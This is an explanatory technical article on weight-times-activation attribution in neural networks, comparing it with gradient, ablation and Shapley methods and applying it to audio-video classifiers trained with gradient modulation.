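# Weight-times-activation attribution: which input groups drive a neural network's prediction

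## How a prediction splits into weights times activations

Weight-times-activation attribution explains a neural network's prediction by splitting it into a sum with one term for each unit in the network's last hidden layer. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit known examples. The network processes an input, such as an image, a sound recording or a row of a table, in layers, each computing its numbers from those of the layer before. The last step usually multiplies each number in the final hidden layer by a weight and adds up the products. Each product is one unit's share of the total.

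Attribution divides one prediction among the features of one input. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a loan model, where an attribution measures how much each feature influenced the decision on one applicant. Features often come in natural groups, such as the sound and the picture of a video, the regions of a photograph, or the income columns and health columns of a table. A group's score is the sum of the weight-times-activation products of all the hidden units it feeds. The score is easy to compute, but it is much less clear what it implies about how the network would have behaved if the group had carried different information, mainly because many hidden units take in several groups at once.

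### Hidden units, logits and contributions

A hidden unit is one number computed inside the network, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. A typical unit forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

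In a classifier, the output layer computes one raw score per class, the logit. Write $h_1, \dots, h_n$ for the activations in the last hidden layer, $w_{cj}$ for the weight that connects unit $j$ to class $c$, and $\beta_c$ for the bias of class $c$. Then

$$z_c = \beta_c + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{cj} h_j .$$

A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities: $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$.

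The contribution of unit $j$ to class $c$ on this input is the product $w_{cj} h_j$. If $G$ is the set of hidden units assigned to one input group, the group score is

$$S_G = \sum_{j \in G} w_{cj} h_j .$$

Both formulas are exact. The contributions and the bias add up to the logit, and so do the group scores and the bias if every unit belongs to exactly one group.

Statisticians have long read linear regressions this way. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value and looking for the large products. All the products together sum to the prediction minus the intercept. In a network, the weight multiplies an activation that earlier layers computed rather than a measured quantity such as age, so the product doesn't show which inputs the activation came from. Class activation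 maps use the same decomposition for images, and direct logit attribution uses it for language models.

### A network with three hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$. Input $a$ is all there is of group A and input $b$ is all there is of group B. The network has three hidden units and one logit:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(b), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

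$$y = 2h_1 - h_2 + 3h_3 + 0.5 .$$

The first unit depends only on group A and the second only on group B. The third is a mixed unit, since its activation depends on both. It stays at zero until $a$ and $b$ together exceed 1. These are the values when each input is either 0 or 1:

| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
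| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

At $a = b = 1$ the contributions are 2, −1 and 3, which with the bias of 0.5 add up to a logit of $y = 4.5$. Setting $b$ to zero lowers $y$ to 2.5, even though the only unit fed by B alone contributes −1. Removing $b$ cancels that −1 but also switches off $h_3$, which contributes 3. B's score of −1 therefore has the wrong sign for predicting the effect of removing B. A's score of 2, from the A-only unit, has the right sign but is too small, since setting $a$ to zero lowers $y$ by 5.

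The analyst has to choose how to assign the mixed unit's 3. Assigning it to A gives A a score of 5 and B a score of −1. Assigning it to B gives each a score of 2, and splitting it evenly gives A 3.5 and B 0.5. The analyst can also report it separately, with 2 for A, −1 for B and 3 for "both". The scores always add up to 4, the logit minus the bias, and the products give no basis for choosing one assignment over another.

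### Gradients, ablation and Shapley values

The other ways of scoring inputs fall into two families, and both run into the mixed unit.

Gradient-based attribution starts from the derivative of the output with respect to an input, which is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the input's value, $x_i \, \partial y / \partial x_i$. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. At $a = b = 1$ all three units are active, so the derivative is $2 + 3 = 5$ with respect to $a$ and $-1 + 3 = 2$ with respect to $b$. Both inputs equal 1, so the scores are also 5 and 2. They add up to 7, although the logit at $(1, 1)$ is only 4 above the logit at $(0, 0)$, because the mixed unit's 3 is counted twice,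 once for each input.

A derivative describes a function only near one point, so it can miss how the output changed before the input reached that point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of zero, even though $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1. The same problem occurs in large networks. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog reports that an image classifier labelled a photograph "fireboat" with probability 0.999961, but the gradient-times-input scores of all the pixels summed to about 0.00005.

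Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big) \, d\alpha .$$

The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In the small network, the mixed unit turns on halfway along the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is 2 on the first half of the line and 5 on the second, which averages to 3.5. For $b$ it is −1 and then 2, which averages to 0.5.

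Perturbation-based attribution changes an input or part of the network, runs the network again and records the difference in output, without computing derivatives. An ablation is a perturbation that removes an input, a unit or a larger component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes zero ablation, mean ablation (which substitutes the average over a dataset) and resample ablation (which substitutes the value from a run on a different input). Zeroing one input at a time in the small network gives 5 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, the same as gradient times input, because $y$ happens to be linear along both changes.

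Ablating inputs one at a time overcounts their effect when two inputs are both needed and undercounts it when either is enough. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output stops rising once the sum of two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, zeroing either one doesn't change the output, so ablation gives each a score of zero, and so does the gradient. Zeroing both would remove the whole effect.

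The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, handles both situations by averaging. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the input groups in the set $S$ are present and the rest sit at their baseline. The Shapley value of group $i$ among $N$ groups is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N| - |S| - 1)!}{|N|!} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big).$$

This is the average change in output from adding group $i$, taken over all orders in which the groups can be added. The small network has two groups, so there are two orders. Adding $a$ first moves the logit from 0.5 to 2.5, a change of 2, and adding $b$ then raises it by another 2. Adding $b$ first changes the logit by −1, and adding $a$ then raises it by 5. The averages are 3.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$.

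| Method, at $a = b = 1$ with a zero baseline | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times activation, mixed unit apart | 2 | −1 | 1 (plus 3 unassigned) |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Zero ablation, one group at a time | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here only because $a$ and $b$ have equal values and play identical roles in $h_3$. At $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$, where the mixed unit has an activation of 0.5, integrated gradients assigns 3 to $a$ and 0 to $b$, while the Shapley values are 2.75 and 0.25. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, where integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$ and the Shapley value assigns half to each input. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

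All of this disagreement comes from the layers below the output layer. Treat the activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ themselves as the inputs, with zero as the baseline, and take the logit as the output. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $h_j$ is $w_j$ everywhere, so gradient times input is $w_j h_j$. Averaging a constant along a line changes nothing, so integrated gradients is

$$(h_j - 0) \int_0^1 w_j \, d\alpha = w_j h_j .$$

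Setting $h_j$ to zero while holding the other activations fixed removes one term from the sum, so the logit falls by $w_j h_j$. The Shapley value of unit $j$ is also $w_j h_j$, because it averages the differences $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$ over sets $S$ of the other units, and every such difference equals $w_j h_j$. DeepLIFT, the method of the two Shrikumar papers, passes differences from a reference input back through the network, and at a linear layer like this one it also multiplies by the plain weight.

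So the methods agree at the output layer, where the other activations are held fixed. But in the small network, setting $b$ to zero also changes $h_3$ from its value of 1. The contribution $w_j h_j$ measures the effect of switching off a unit, and it measures the effect of removing an input group only to the extent that the group has its own units.

### Changes that leave the predictions alone

Two networks can compute the same predictions with different weights, so it matters which scores stay the same between them. For example, the networks may differ only in the scale of their units. For any positive $k$, $\text{ReLU}(kx) = k\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, so one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10 without changing the network's predictions. In the small network, $h_1$ would become 10, its outgoing weight would become 0.2, and its contribution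 would still be 2. However, this rescaling can change a ranking of units by activation alone or by weight alone.

A change in how the hidden layer divides up the work does more damage. For inputs that are never negative, $\text{ReLU}(a)$ equals $\text{ReLU}(a + b) - \text{ReLU}(b)$. Substituting this into the small network gives

$$y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(a + b) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(b) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1) + 0.5,$$

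which has the same value as before on every such input. At $a = b = 1$ the contributions are now 4, −3 and 3. Group A no longer has a unit of its own, and the B-only unit has gone from −1 to −3. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attributions to the inputs ought to be the same for any two networks that compute the same function, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Integrated gradients and Shapley values on $a$ and $b$ meet it. Group scores don't, and that is a real cost of reading them off one particular set of hidden units.

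The softmax makes room for a further kind of change. Suppose one adds the same vector $u$ to the output weights of every class. Each logit rises by the same amount, $t = \sum_j u_j h_j$, and

$$\frac{e^{z_c + t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + t}} = \frac{e^t e^{z_c}}{e^t \sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c .$$

Adding the same number $u_j$ to the weight of unit $j$ in every class changes the unit's contribution to every logit by $u_j h_j$, but leaves all the probabilities unchanged on every input. For example, suppose the logit for "yes" is $y$ and the logit for "no" is 0 on every input. Adding 4 to the weight of $h_2$ in both classes changes the contribution of $h_2$ to "yes" from −1 to +3, but the probability of "yes" stays at 0.989.

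Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, a standard image classifier, by adding the same term to every logit: ten times the summed activations at the upper-left position of the last pooling layer. This left the probabilities unchanged. A gradient-based heat map computed from the logits then highlighted the upper-left corner, whether the picture showed a soccer ball, a maze drawn on grass or a dog, while the map computed from the probabilities stayed on the object. They also show that further training would leave the added term in place, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, which the term doesn't affect. They think something similar could conceivably arise in a network that nobody has tampered with.

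One response is to attribute the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas lean toward this, and their companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), reports that gradients of log-probabilities and plain probabilities gave mostly similar-looking results. But a probability isn't a sum of unit contributions, and near 0 and 1 it changes little with the logit. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) consider a sigmoid output (the two-class version of a softmax) applied to $x_1 + x_2$. With $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 0$, the first input gets a score of 0.5. With both at 100, it gets 0.25, though its contribution to the logit is the same. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value.

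The difference between two logits avoids both troubles. For classes $c$ and $d$,

$$z_c - z_d = (\beta_c - \beta_d) + \sum_j (w_{cj} - w_{dj}) h_j ,$$

which is still a sum over units, and any shared vector $u$ drops out. In the yes/no example $h_2$ scores −1 before and after the change. With many classes and no obvious rival, one can subtract the average contribution over all classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend in the 2017 paper. A unit that pushes every class equally then scores zero, as it should. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the other measures they compare, with one reservation that applies when someone intervenes on the network: the difference can grow because the wrong answer got worse, so it is worth looking at the two logits separately as well.

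### What the activation is measured against

The product $w_j h_j$ implicitly compares the activation $h_j$ with zero. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) make this point about coefficient times feature value in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, using the example of a linear model that makes a prediction about a man from his height, weight and gender. Gender gets a score of 0 if the data code male as 0 and −10 if they code male as 1, even though the person, the model's behaviour and the prediction are the same in both cases.

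Hidden units have the same problem. A tanh unit ranges from −1 to 1 and a sigmoid unit from 0 to 1. Because $\tanh(x) = 2\sigma(2x) - 1$, we can replace a tanh unit of outgoing weight $w$ with a sigmoid unit of doubled input and outgoing weight $2w$, and lower the bias by $w$, without changing the prediction. But when $x = 0$, the tanh unit contributes 0 and the sigmoid unit contributes $w$. For a ReLU unit, zero at least means that the unit is off. That state may still be rare, since some units are on for every input in the data.

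The remedy is to name the comparison. Let $x'$ be another example and let $h'_j$ be the activations it produces. Writing out both logits and subtracting gives

$$y(x) - y(x') = \Big(\beta + \sum_j w_j h_j\Big) - \Big(\beta + \sum_j w_j h'_j\Big) = \sum_j w_j (h_j - h'_j).$$

The bias cancels, and each unit's contribution becomes $w_j (h_j - h'_j)$. Adding a constant to a unit's activation no longer affects its score, because the constant appears in both terms. Relative to the example $a = 1$, $b = 0$, the input $a = b = 1$ has a contribution of −1 from the B-only unit, 3 from the mixed unit and 0 from the remaining unit. These sum to 2, which is how much the output drops when $b$ is set to zero.

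A baseline of zero inputs generally differs from a baseline of zero activations. They coincide in the small network because all three units are off at $(0, 0)$. If the third unit were $\text{ReLU}(a + b + 1)$, its activation would be 1 when both inputs are zero. DeepLIFT avoids confusing the two by fixing a reference input and running it through the network to get the reference activations.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that for linear models, averaging the scores over many baselines gives the same result as using the average baseline once. If every example in a dataset serves as a baseline, a unit's average score at the output layer is therefore $w_j (h_j - \bar h_j)$, where $\bar h_j$ is its mean activation. Running the mean input through the network is not a substitute for computing $\bar h_j$, because the two results can differ. For example,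 the inputs $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ give the mixed unit a mean activation of 0.5, but the input halfway between them gives it an activation of 0.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used a blank image. For DNA sequences they got sensible results from either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the network's score is close to zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. A mean can be a bad baseline for categorical inputs. In Chen and colleagues' model, the average gender is half male and half female, a value that no row of the data contains.

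Shapley values also require a choice of how to fill in the missing features. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common options: draw them at random from the data, draw them conditionally on the features that are present, or generate them from a causal model. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats the conditional version as standard. However, this version can give credit to features the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrate this with a function that depends on $y$ alone. In their data an unusual value of $y$ always comes with an unusual value of $x$, so learning $x$ reveals $y$, and the conditional Shapley values split the credit equally between the two. They also fitted a linear model to a diabetes dataset that ignored seven of its ten features, and the conditional method gave those seven non-zero scores.

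The equality at the output layer fails in the same way. If two hidden units always have the same activation and only one has a non-zero weight, conditional Shapley values assign half the credit to the unit with weight zero, while the weight-times-activation product assigns it none. The equality holds for a fixed baseline and for replacement values that ignore the correlations between units.

### Averaging over many inputs

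People usually want to describe the network as a whole rather than a single prediction, so they average group scores over a dataset. The result depends heavily on how they average. Let $S_G(x)$ be the score of group $G$ on input $x$, always for the same logit. Suppose a group P scores +2 on one input and −2 on another, while a unit Q is always on at the same value and scores +2 on both.

| Rule | P (+2, −2) | Q (+2, +2) |
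|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 2 |
| Mean absolute value | 2 | 2 |
| Share of the total absolute score | 50% | 50% |
| Mean per class, if the inputs belong to different classes | +2 and −2 | +2 and +2 |
| Variance | 4 | 0 |

The signed mean makes P look irrelevant, though P moves the logit on every input. *AtP* (2024), a study of which components drive a language model's behaviour, averages the absolute values of effects because positive and negative effects cancelled often enough to risk hiding components that mattered. It measures this with a cancellation ratio, 1 − |sum of effects| / (sum of |effects|), which is 1 for P (complete cancellation) and 0 for Q (no cancellation).

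Letting positive and negative attributions cancel is sometimes useful. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026), which uses attributions to decide which channels of a recording to keep, compares averaging before and after taking absolute values. Averaging first plays down features whose attributions change sign between samples, while taking absolute values first picks out the most active features regardless of sign. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found a similar trade-off within single images, where the averaging runs over points between the baseline and the input. A signed map concentrated on the object because the background's effects cancelled, but the method's own tests still detected changes in output when the supposedly unimportant regions changed.

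Absolute values can also be taken at two levels, on the group score or on each unit's contribution. If one unit in a group contributes +3 and another −3, the group score is 0, and averaging over data points cannot recover the two contributions. Summing $|w_j h_j|$ inside the group gives 6, but group scores computed this way no longer add up to the logit, and they grow with the number of units that offset each other.

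Shares are easy to read but can mislead, because they depend on how they are calculated. The contributions of 2, −1 and 3 in the small network are 50%, −25% and 75% of their sum, or 33%, 17% and 50% of their absolute total. Signed shares become very large when the contributions nearly cancel, because their sum is close to zero. Results over several inputs also depend on whether we average the shares or sum the scores first. If A and B score 1 and 1 on one input and 9 and 1 on the next, A's average share is 70%, but its share of the summed scores is 83%.

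Q exposes a different weakness. It ranks as high as P by mean absolute value and higher by signed mean, but it adds the same 2 to the logit on every input, so it doesn't help distinguish between inputs. Deleting it and adding 2 to the bias would leave every prediction unchanged. Ranking by variance avoids this problem, because Q's variance is 0. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) proposed variance as a rule for merging several attribution maps into one, where it also favors spread over a high mean. For example, the scores −1, 1, 0, 0 have mean 0 and variance 2/3, whereas 1, 1, 1, 0 have a larger mean, 3/4, but a variance of only 1/4.

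Subtracting a mean baseline has the same effect, because the contribution $w_j (h_j - \bar h_j)$ is zero for Q on every input. The square of this contribution, averaged over the data, is $w_j^2 \, \text{Var}(h_j)$, which is the variance of the plain contribution $w_j h_j$. *CIMLA* (2023), which presents a method for comparing gene networks, uses the square root of that average as its global score and notes that, for a linear model whose inputs have unit variance, this score reduces to $|w_j|$, the usual measure of importance in a regression.

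The mean per class is the most informative rule for P if the two inputs belong to different classes, because it shows whether a group pushes towards a class when that class is present and away from it otherwise. It still has Q's problem that a group can have a high mean in one class because its mean is high in all of them, so comparing means between classes matters more than any single mean.

### Three meanings of "the network relies on this group"

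People use high scores as evidence of reliance, and they mean at least three different things by the word.

In the weakest sense, a group drives a prediction if it can affect the output at all. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, say that a function can do without a feature, over some set of inputs, if any two inputs in the set that agree on all the other features get the same output. They show that a SHAP value of zero does not guarantee this. SHAP, the most popular way of computing Shapley values for predictions, fills in missing features from the data without regard to the features that are present, and practitioners commonly drop features whose mean absolute SHAP value is small. In the paper's counterexample, the data points lie on a ring in the plane, and the first feature affects the function's value but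 has a SHAP value of zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because SHAP also evaluates the function at combinations of features that fall off the ring, and they chose the function's values there to make the SHAP value zero.

They fix this by shuffling each column of the data independently before computing and averaging the scores, so that the average also covers the unfamiliar combinations. They prove that a small score then justifies dropping the feature. Group scores have no such guarantee. If we delete $h_2$ from the small network, group B has no unit of its own, so its score is zero by construction, even though the logit still depends on $b$ through $h_3$.

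A second sense is how far the output for one prediction moves when the group's input is replaced with another value. This is undefined until the replacement is specified. Starting from $a = b = 1$, replacing $b$ by 0 lowers the logit by 2, replacing it by 0.5 lowers it by 1, and replacing it by 2 raises it by 2. The change can also be zero for a group that matters. At $a = 0$, $b = 1.5$, the logit is 0.5, and replacing $b$ by 0 leaves it unchanged because the B-only unit's −1.5 and the mixed unit's +1.5 cancel. Any replacement value between 0 and 1.5 would have lowered the logit.

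The third sense is about performance over a dataset. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines model reliance as the change in a model's loss, its average error, when a new random draw replaces the feature. This can be zero even when predictions change a lot. Suppose the network answers "yes" whenever $y$ is positive, and every example in the dataset has $a = 1$ and $b$ equal to 0 or 1. The logit is then 2.5 or 4.5. Shuffling $b$ among the examples shifts many logits by 2 but changes no decisions, so accuracy stays the same. Near the threshold, a small change in the logit can flip the answer, as when $a = 0$ and changing $b$ from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the logit from 0.1 to −0.1.

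*Explaining by Removing* (2020) separates existing methods that explain a prediction from those that explain the loss, either on one example or over a whole dataset. Weight-times-activation scores explain a prediction. They don't use the correct labels, so they cannot show whether an input group makes the prediction more or less accurate.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) warns about the popular shortcut of training a second model without the feature and comparing the two losses. This comparison measures how much the training procedure needs the feature. A network can depend heavily on one column of a table even if a network retrained without that column would do just as well by using another column that holds the same information.

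## Audio and video inputs joined at the output layer

Mixed units disappear when each input group has its own encoder and the groups meet only at the output layer. An encoder is a stack of layers that turns one kind of input into a list of activations. In *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers of this kind that label short video clips. One encoder takes the soundtrack as a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and the other takes one to three still frames. The network joins the two lists of activations end to end, and a single linear layer computes the logits. During training, Peng and colleagues used the group scores for audio and video to decide which modality to slow down.

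### An exact split of the logits

Let $\varphi^a$ and $\varphi^v$ be the audio and video activations for one clip. The output weights form a matrix $W$ with one row per class and one column per activation. Cutting the matrix where the audio columns end gives $W = [W^a, W^v]$, so

$$z = W \begin{bmatrix} \varphi^a \\ \varphi^v \end{bmatrix} + b = W^a \varphi^a + W^v \varphi^v + b .$$

The entry of $W^a \varphi^a$ for class $c$ is the sum of $w_{cj} h_j$ over the audio units, which is audio's group score for that class. This score is exact and leaves no remainder to assign.

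These scores also predict the effect of changing the input, unlike those in the network with three hidden units. Suppose we replace the soundtrack with one from another clip. The video encoder doesn't receive the sound, so $\varphi^v$ stays the same and the logits change by exactly $W^a(\varphi^{a\prime} - \varphi^a)$, the difference between the two audio scores. For a given replacement, the scores therefore measure reliance exactly, at least on the scale of the logits.

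### Using the scores to slow one encoder

The split also suggests how one modality can slow the other's learning. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - 1$ for the correct class and $p_c$ for the others, and both encoders learn from these same errors. Suppose there are two classes and audio alone puts the correct logit 4 above the other. The correct class then has probability 0.982 and an error of −0.018. If neither modality contributed anything, the error would be −0.5, about 28 times larger. So once audio gets most clips right, the video encoder learns slowly, even if its activations are still poor.

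Peng and colleagues trained networks on CREMA-D, a dataset of 7,442 clips in which actors speak a few words expressing one of six emotions. A network trained on audio alone reached 52.5% accuracy, while one trained on audio and video together reached 51.7%.

To find out which modality is ahead, they give each one half of the bias and compute the probability of the correct class from that modality's part of the sum. For clip $i$ with correct class $y_i$,

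$$s_i^a = \text{softmax}\big(W^a \varphi_i^a + \tfrac{b}{2}\big)_{y_i}, \qquad s_i^v = \text{softmax}\big(W^v \varphi_i^v + \tfrac{b}{2}\big)_{y_i} .$$

They then sum over the mini-batch $B$, the random handful of clips in one training step, and take the discrepancy ratio

$$\rho^a = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} s_i^a}{\sum_{i \in B} s_i^v}, \qquad \rho^v = \frac{1}{\rho^a} .$$

If a modality's ratio $\rho$ is above 1, the method shrinks its encoder's steps by multiplying the gradient by $k = 1 - \tanh(\alpha \rho)$, where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1 chosen on held-out data. It leaves the other encoder's gradient alone. For example, if the audio probabilities in a batch of 64 sum to 48 and the video probabilities to 32, then $\rho^a = 1.5$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the audio encoder's steps shrink to about 36% of their normal size. The video encoder benefits only indirectly, because audio improves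 more slowly and the shared errors stay large for longer.

Smaller gradients also vary less from one mini-batch to the next, and this random variation seems to help networks generalise. Peng and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the gradients, and call the whole method OGM-GE (on-the-fly gradient modulation with generalization enhancement).

### What the accuracy gains show

They tested it on CREMA-D, Kinetics-Sounds (31 human actions) and VGGSound (309 kinds of sound event). In the same group's follow-up, *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests with smaller batches and a gentler formula, $k = 1 - \alpha \tanh(\rho - 1)$, which barely slows a modality that is only slightly ahead.

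| Accuracy (%) | 2022, without | 2022, with | 2024, without | 2024, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 51.7 | 61.9 | 66.9 | 74.6 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 59.8 | 62.3 or 63.1 | 63.0 | 65.4 |
| VGGSound | 49.1 | 50.6 | 52.7 | 53.6 |

(Peng and colleagues give both Kinetics-Sounds figures, in different tables.) The method helped every time, but the size of the gain on CREMA-D is uncertain because the ordinary network improved by 15 points between the two papers, more than the method added in either. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) reports a rerun with one frame per clip in which OGM-GE added 2.17 points, reaching 62.47% with a standard deviation of 1.42.

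Acting on the ratio improves accuracy, but this doesn't show that the ratio measures how much the network relies on each modality, because much of the gain occurs without the ratio. When Peng and colleagues added only the noise, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.2% on CREMA-D and from 49.1% to 50.3% on VGGSound. Using the ratio without the noise gave 59.0% on CREMA-D. Either change alone accounts for most of the improvement.

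Other ways of measuring the imbalance worked about as well. In the 2024 follow-up, Wei and colleagues replaced the ratio of the summed scores with their difference and got the same 65.4% on Kinetics-Sounds. On UCF-101, where the two inputs are colour frames and motion between frames, the difference gave 80.8% and the ratio 81.5%, against 80.5% with neither. Five ways of dividing the bias between the modalities gave between 73.9% and 74.7% on CREMA-D. They also tried an older method, ModDrop, which drops modalities at random with a fixed probability, without measuring imbalance. It did worse than gradient modulation on CREMA-D (69.9%) but slightly better on Kinetics-Sounds (65.9%). If such different measurements lead to similar accuracy, we can't use accuracy to judge which one measures reliance correctly.

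It is also unclear whether the method improves the encoders, which was its purpose. Peng and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a new classifier on top of it and found that both modalities had improved on VGGSound. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) reports a similar test on the same dataset, with almost no change for video (15.60%, against 15.56% with ordinary training) and a drop for audio (41.95%, against 43.44%).

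Balance between modalities is also not a reliable sign of a good network. *BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods on seven datasets and concluded that greater balance doesn't guarantee better performance. On CREMA-D, *PDMP* (2026) reports the best accuracy when the two modalities are weighted unequally, and *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning* (2025) argues that the ideal weighting follows the inverse of each modality's variance. *Regularizing modality contribution drift in multimodal continual learning* (2026) points out that a modality may also contribute little because the task doesn't need it, rather than because its encoder needs more training.

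### The correct label changes what the ratio measures

Unlike the group scores $W^a \varphi^a$ and $W^v \varphi^v$, the values $s^a$ and $s^v$ depend on the correct answer, so their ratio partly measures how well each modality predicts it. Suppose there are two classes and no bias. Audio's group score favors the wrong class by 3, and video's favors the right class by 1. The network gets the clip wrong because of the audio. But $s^a$ is 0.047 and $s^v$ is 0.731, so the ratio makes video about 15 times "stronger" on this clip, even though audio had more influence on the answer.

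That may be acceptable for a training method, which needs to know which encoder is behind. But *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) argues that scores built from softmax outputs measure how well each modality fits the data, not how much it helps distinguish the classes.

Summing over the mini-batch also hides differences between clips. If audio scores 0.9 and 0.2 on two clips and video scores 0.3 and 0.8, both sums are 1.1 and the ratio is 1, even though audio scores much higher on the first clip and video scores much higher on the second.

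### When both encoders carry the same signal

A clip of someone playing the saxophone may be easy to recognise from either the sound or the picture. Take the extreme case, in which both encoders produce the same activations $\varphi$ on every clip in the data. For any matrix $C$ of the right size,

$$W^a \varphi + W^v \varphi = (W^a + C)\,\varphi + (W^v - C)\,\varphi .$$

We can therefore move as much credit as we like from one modality to the other without changing a single prediction on the data. Suppose the correct class leads by 4 in a two-class problem with no bias:

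| Lead from audio | Lead from video | Probability of correct class | $s^a$ | $s^v$ | $\rho^a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 1.96 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.119 | 8.37 |

These four networks differ only on clips whose sound and picture disagree. If we keep the soundtrack but replace the video with one that carries the opposite signal, the lead falls from 4 to 0 in the network that splits the credit evenly, stays at 4 in the one that ignores video, and rises to 8 in the one where video counts against the answer. So the scores correctly show how each network would respond to a mismatched clip. They don't show which modality holds information that the other lacks, because in this example both carry the same information.

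In practice, the split depends partly on the scale of the activations. The gradient for an output weight is the error times the activation it multiplies, so weights on larger activations grow faster. Suppose the video encoder produces the same signal as the audio encoder but three times as large, and we train only the output layer, starting from weights of zero. Every step changes the video weights three times as much as the audio weights, so they end up three times as large. Because the video activations are also three times as large, video's contribution is nine times audio's, and it gets 90% of the credit for information that both encoders carry equally. Real encoders also change during training and overlap only in part, but the credit for any signal they share can still be divided in different ways without changing the prediction.

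### Shapley values for whole modalities

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Balanced Active Learning for Multimodal Classification*, compute Shapley values for two modalities from the concatenated activations and remove a modality by setting its activations to zero:

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ V(\varphi^a, \varphi^v) - V(0, \varphi^v) + V(\varphi^a, 0) - V(0, 0) \big] .$$

If $V$ is a logit of the classifier above, both differences equal audio's group score, so $\phi_a$ does too. The Shapley value therefore doesn't settle how to share credit between redundant modalities. For a network whose lead of 4 comes entirely from audio, the Shapley values are 4 for audio and 0 for video. Conditional Shapley values would split the credit evenly for all four networks in the table, which would hide the differences between them.

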